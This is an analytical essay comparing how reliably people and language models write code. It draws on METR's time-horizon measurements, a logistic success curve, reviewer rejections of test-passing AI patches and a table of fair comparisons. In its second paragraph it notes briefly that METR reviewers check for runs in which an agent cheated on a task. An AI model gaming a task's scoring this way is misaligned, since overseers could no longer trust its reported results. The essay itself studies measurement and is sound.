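Comparing defect counts in code written by people and by models can easily mislead, because people and models get different work. Suppose models fail on 3% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, and people fail on 2% and 10%. The people are more reliable on both, but if 90% of the models' tasks are easy and only half of the people's are, the models will have the lower overall failure rate, 4.2% compared with 6%.

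METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, avoids this by giving people and models the same tasks. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions as the models and may use the same tools. The models work as agents, so they can take many steps and try things out. Software scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which an agent cheated.

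METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model should complete half the time. The figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, not the model's speed. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people do.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

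This is strong evidence against the general claim that language models cannot write code as reliably as people. It provides little evidence about text-only training, because the models were also trained with rewards and could use tools. But METR explains that the agents work so quickly because they take fewer actions than people and can often write code in one go where a person works step by step. On such tasks, a strong model appears to rely less on trial and error, and so on execution, than the professionals do.

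Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. We would expect this pattern if much of the progress in coding came from rewards based on checkable results, although tasks that require judgement may also be harder for other reasons.

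Code that passes its tests can also be rejected by human reviewers. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers rejected half of the AI-written patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, because of poor code quality or broken project conventions. Maintainers also reject patches written by people, so the figure does not measure how far models lag behind human programmers. But running the tests again would not have prevented these rejections, because the patches had already passed.

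### Success half the time

A model with a 27-hour horizon fails on about half of the tasks of that length, which is far too often for anyone who wants to use its code without checking it.

METR gets the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. If $t$ is the time a person needs and $h$ is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

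where $\beta$ determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the fraction is one half. GPT-5, from 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, as tdo noted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). These two values give a $\beta$ of about 0.81, and extending the curve gives the last three rows here:

| Required success rate | Length of task for GPT-5 |
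|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | about 9 minutes |
| 95% | about 4 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

The last rows illustrate the shape of the curve but are poor estimates of GPT-5's real reliability. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a single broken task could change the result. The curve is also doubtful for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for the models. If so, shortening a task within that range will hardly make a model more reliable.

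A model that succeeds half the time overall may always succeed on some tasks and always fail on others. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed half its attempts in the mixed group, it would succeed 50% of the time with one attempt per task. Even with unlimited attempts and a perfect way of choosing among them, it would solve only about 67% of the tasks.

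People also fail some of these tasks, so the model's 50% success rate should not be compared with a perfect human record. METR bases the length of most tasks on the times of people who completed them, and leaves out those who tried and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that counting the failed attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks are harder for people than the recorded times suggest. A model with a two-hour horizon may therefore be less reliable than a skilled person on two-hour tasks, or about as reliable, and finding out which requires comparing their success rates directly.

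For the longest tasks, the time a person would need has often been estimated rather than measured. In the set that METR introduced in January 2026, 31 tasks were supposed to take people at least eight hours, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people had been timed on only five of them. The results for strong models were therefore imprecise. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

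METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of a company's existing code. METR therefore compares the people who do them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who had worked on a project for years would finish the same task much sooner. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures for research work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates derived from METR's horizons and a general index of capability. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The two kinds of figure measure different work, so the ratios do not show that METR's measurements are wrong, but they suggest that results on tidy tasks are little help in predicting how often a model can be left alone with a messy one.

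### Who should be compared with whom

People often compare a base model that answers once with a programmer who has an editor, a compiler and several hours. This comparison is reasonable for deciding which of them should do a job, if those are the actual choices. It is an unfair test of why the model makes mistakes, because the programmer can run the code, look things up and revise, and has also spent years running other programs.

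That experience matters as much as the computer on the desk. A Cleanroom developer could not run the program being written but had learned to program by running things. So has a student who writes code on paper in an exam. Neither is in the position of a model trained on text alone:

| Ran code while learning | Can run code now | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A programmer at work | A coding agent trained with rewards |
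| Yes | No | A Cleanroom author, or a student in a paper exam | The same model without tools |
| No | Yes | Someone who has only read a textbook, on their first day at a computer | A base model given a way to run code |
| No | No | The same reader, with only a pencil | A base model that answers once |

People and models can be compared fairly only when both can run their code or neither can. Models did very well in METR's experiments, where they could run code. Cleanroom programmers, who did not run their code, should be compared with Lin and colleagues' agents when those agents were not allowed to run the project.

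The people in the tracing and debugging experiments, and the professionals METR recruits, also had practical programming experience, so their results cannot fill the last two rows. There is therefore little evidence from people that bears on the argument about text-only training. Most programmers would probably expect someone who had read a thousand books on Python but never run a line of code to write poor programs at first. But even testing such a person would not settle what a language model can learn, because the model has read far more code.

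The second row does allow a test of what running code adds while someone is writing. Let $E$ be the share of tasks that fail. The gap between a model that cannot run code and a person who can is then

$$E_{\text{model, no run}} - E_{\text{person, run}} = \left(E_{\text{model, no run}} - E_{\text{model, run}}\right) + \left(E_{\text{model, run}} - E_{\text{person, run}}\right)$$

The gap between the model's failure rate and a person's can be split into the part that disappears when the model can run code and the part that remains. Suppose the model fails on 30% of tasks without running code and on 12% with it, while the person fails on 8%. The gap is 22 points, and the model's inability to run code accounts for 18 of them. If the model still failed on 28% when it could run code, that inability would account for only 2 points, and other causes would have to explain most of the gap.

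Lin and colleagues' two commercial agents, whose models had already been through reward training, gained only 1.25 points on average from being able to run code. A base model might gain much more, because it has more mistakes to find, or less, because it has never practised using the results. Gehring and colleagues' instruction-tuned models hardly improved when they saw their failed tests, which suggests that a smaller gain is a real possibility.

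The same test for programmers would compare their failures with and without a computer, on the same tasks and with the same time. Selby and colleagues' experiment comes closest. In it, the teams that could not run their code did better, with the help of specifications and reviewers. Giving a model the same help, including a reviewer that does not share its mistakes, would be a fairer test of what it can do without execution than asking for a program in a single answer.
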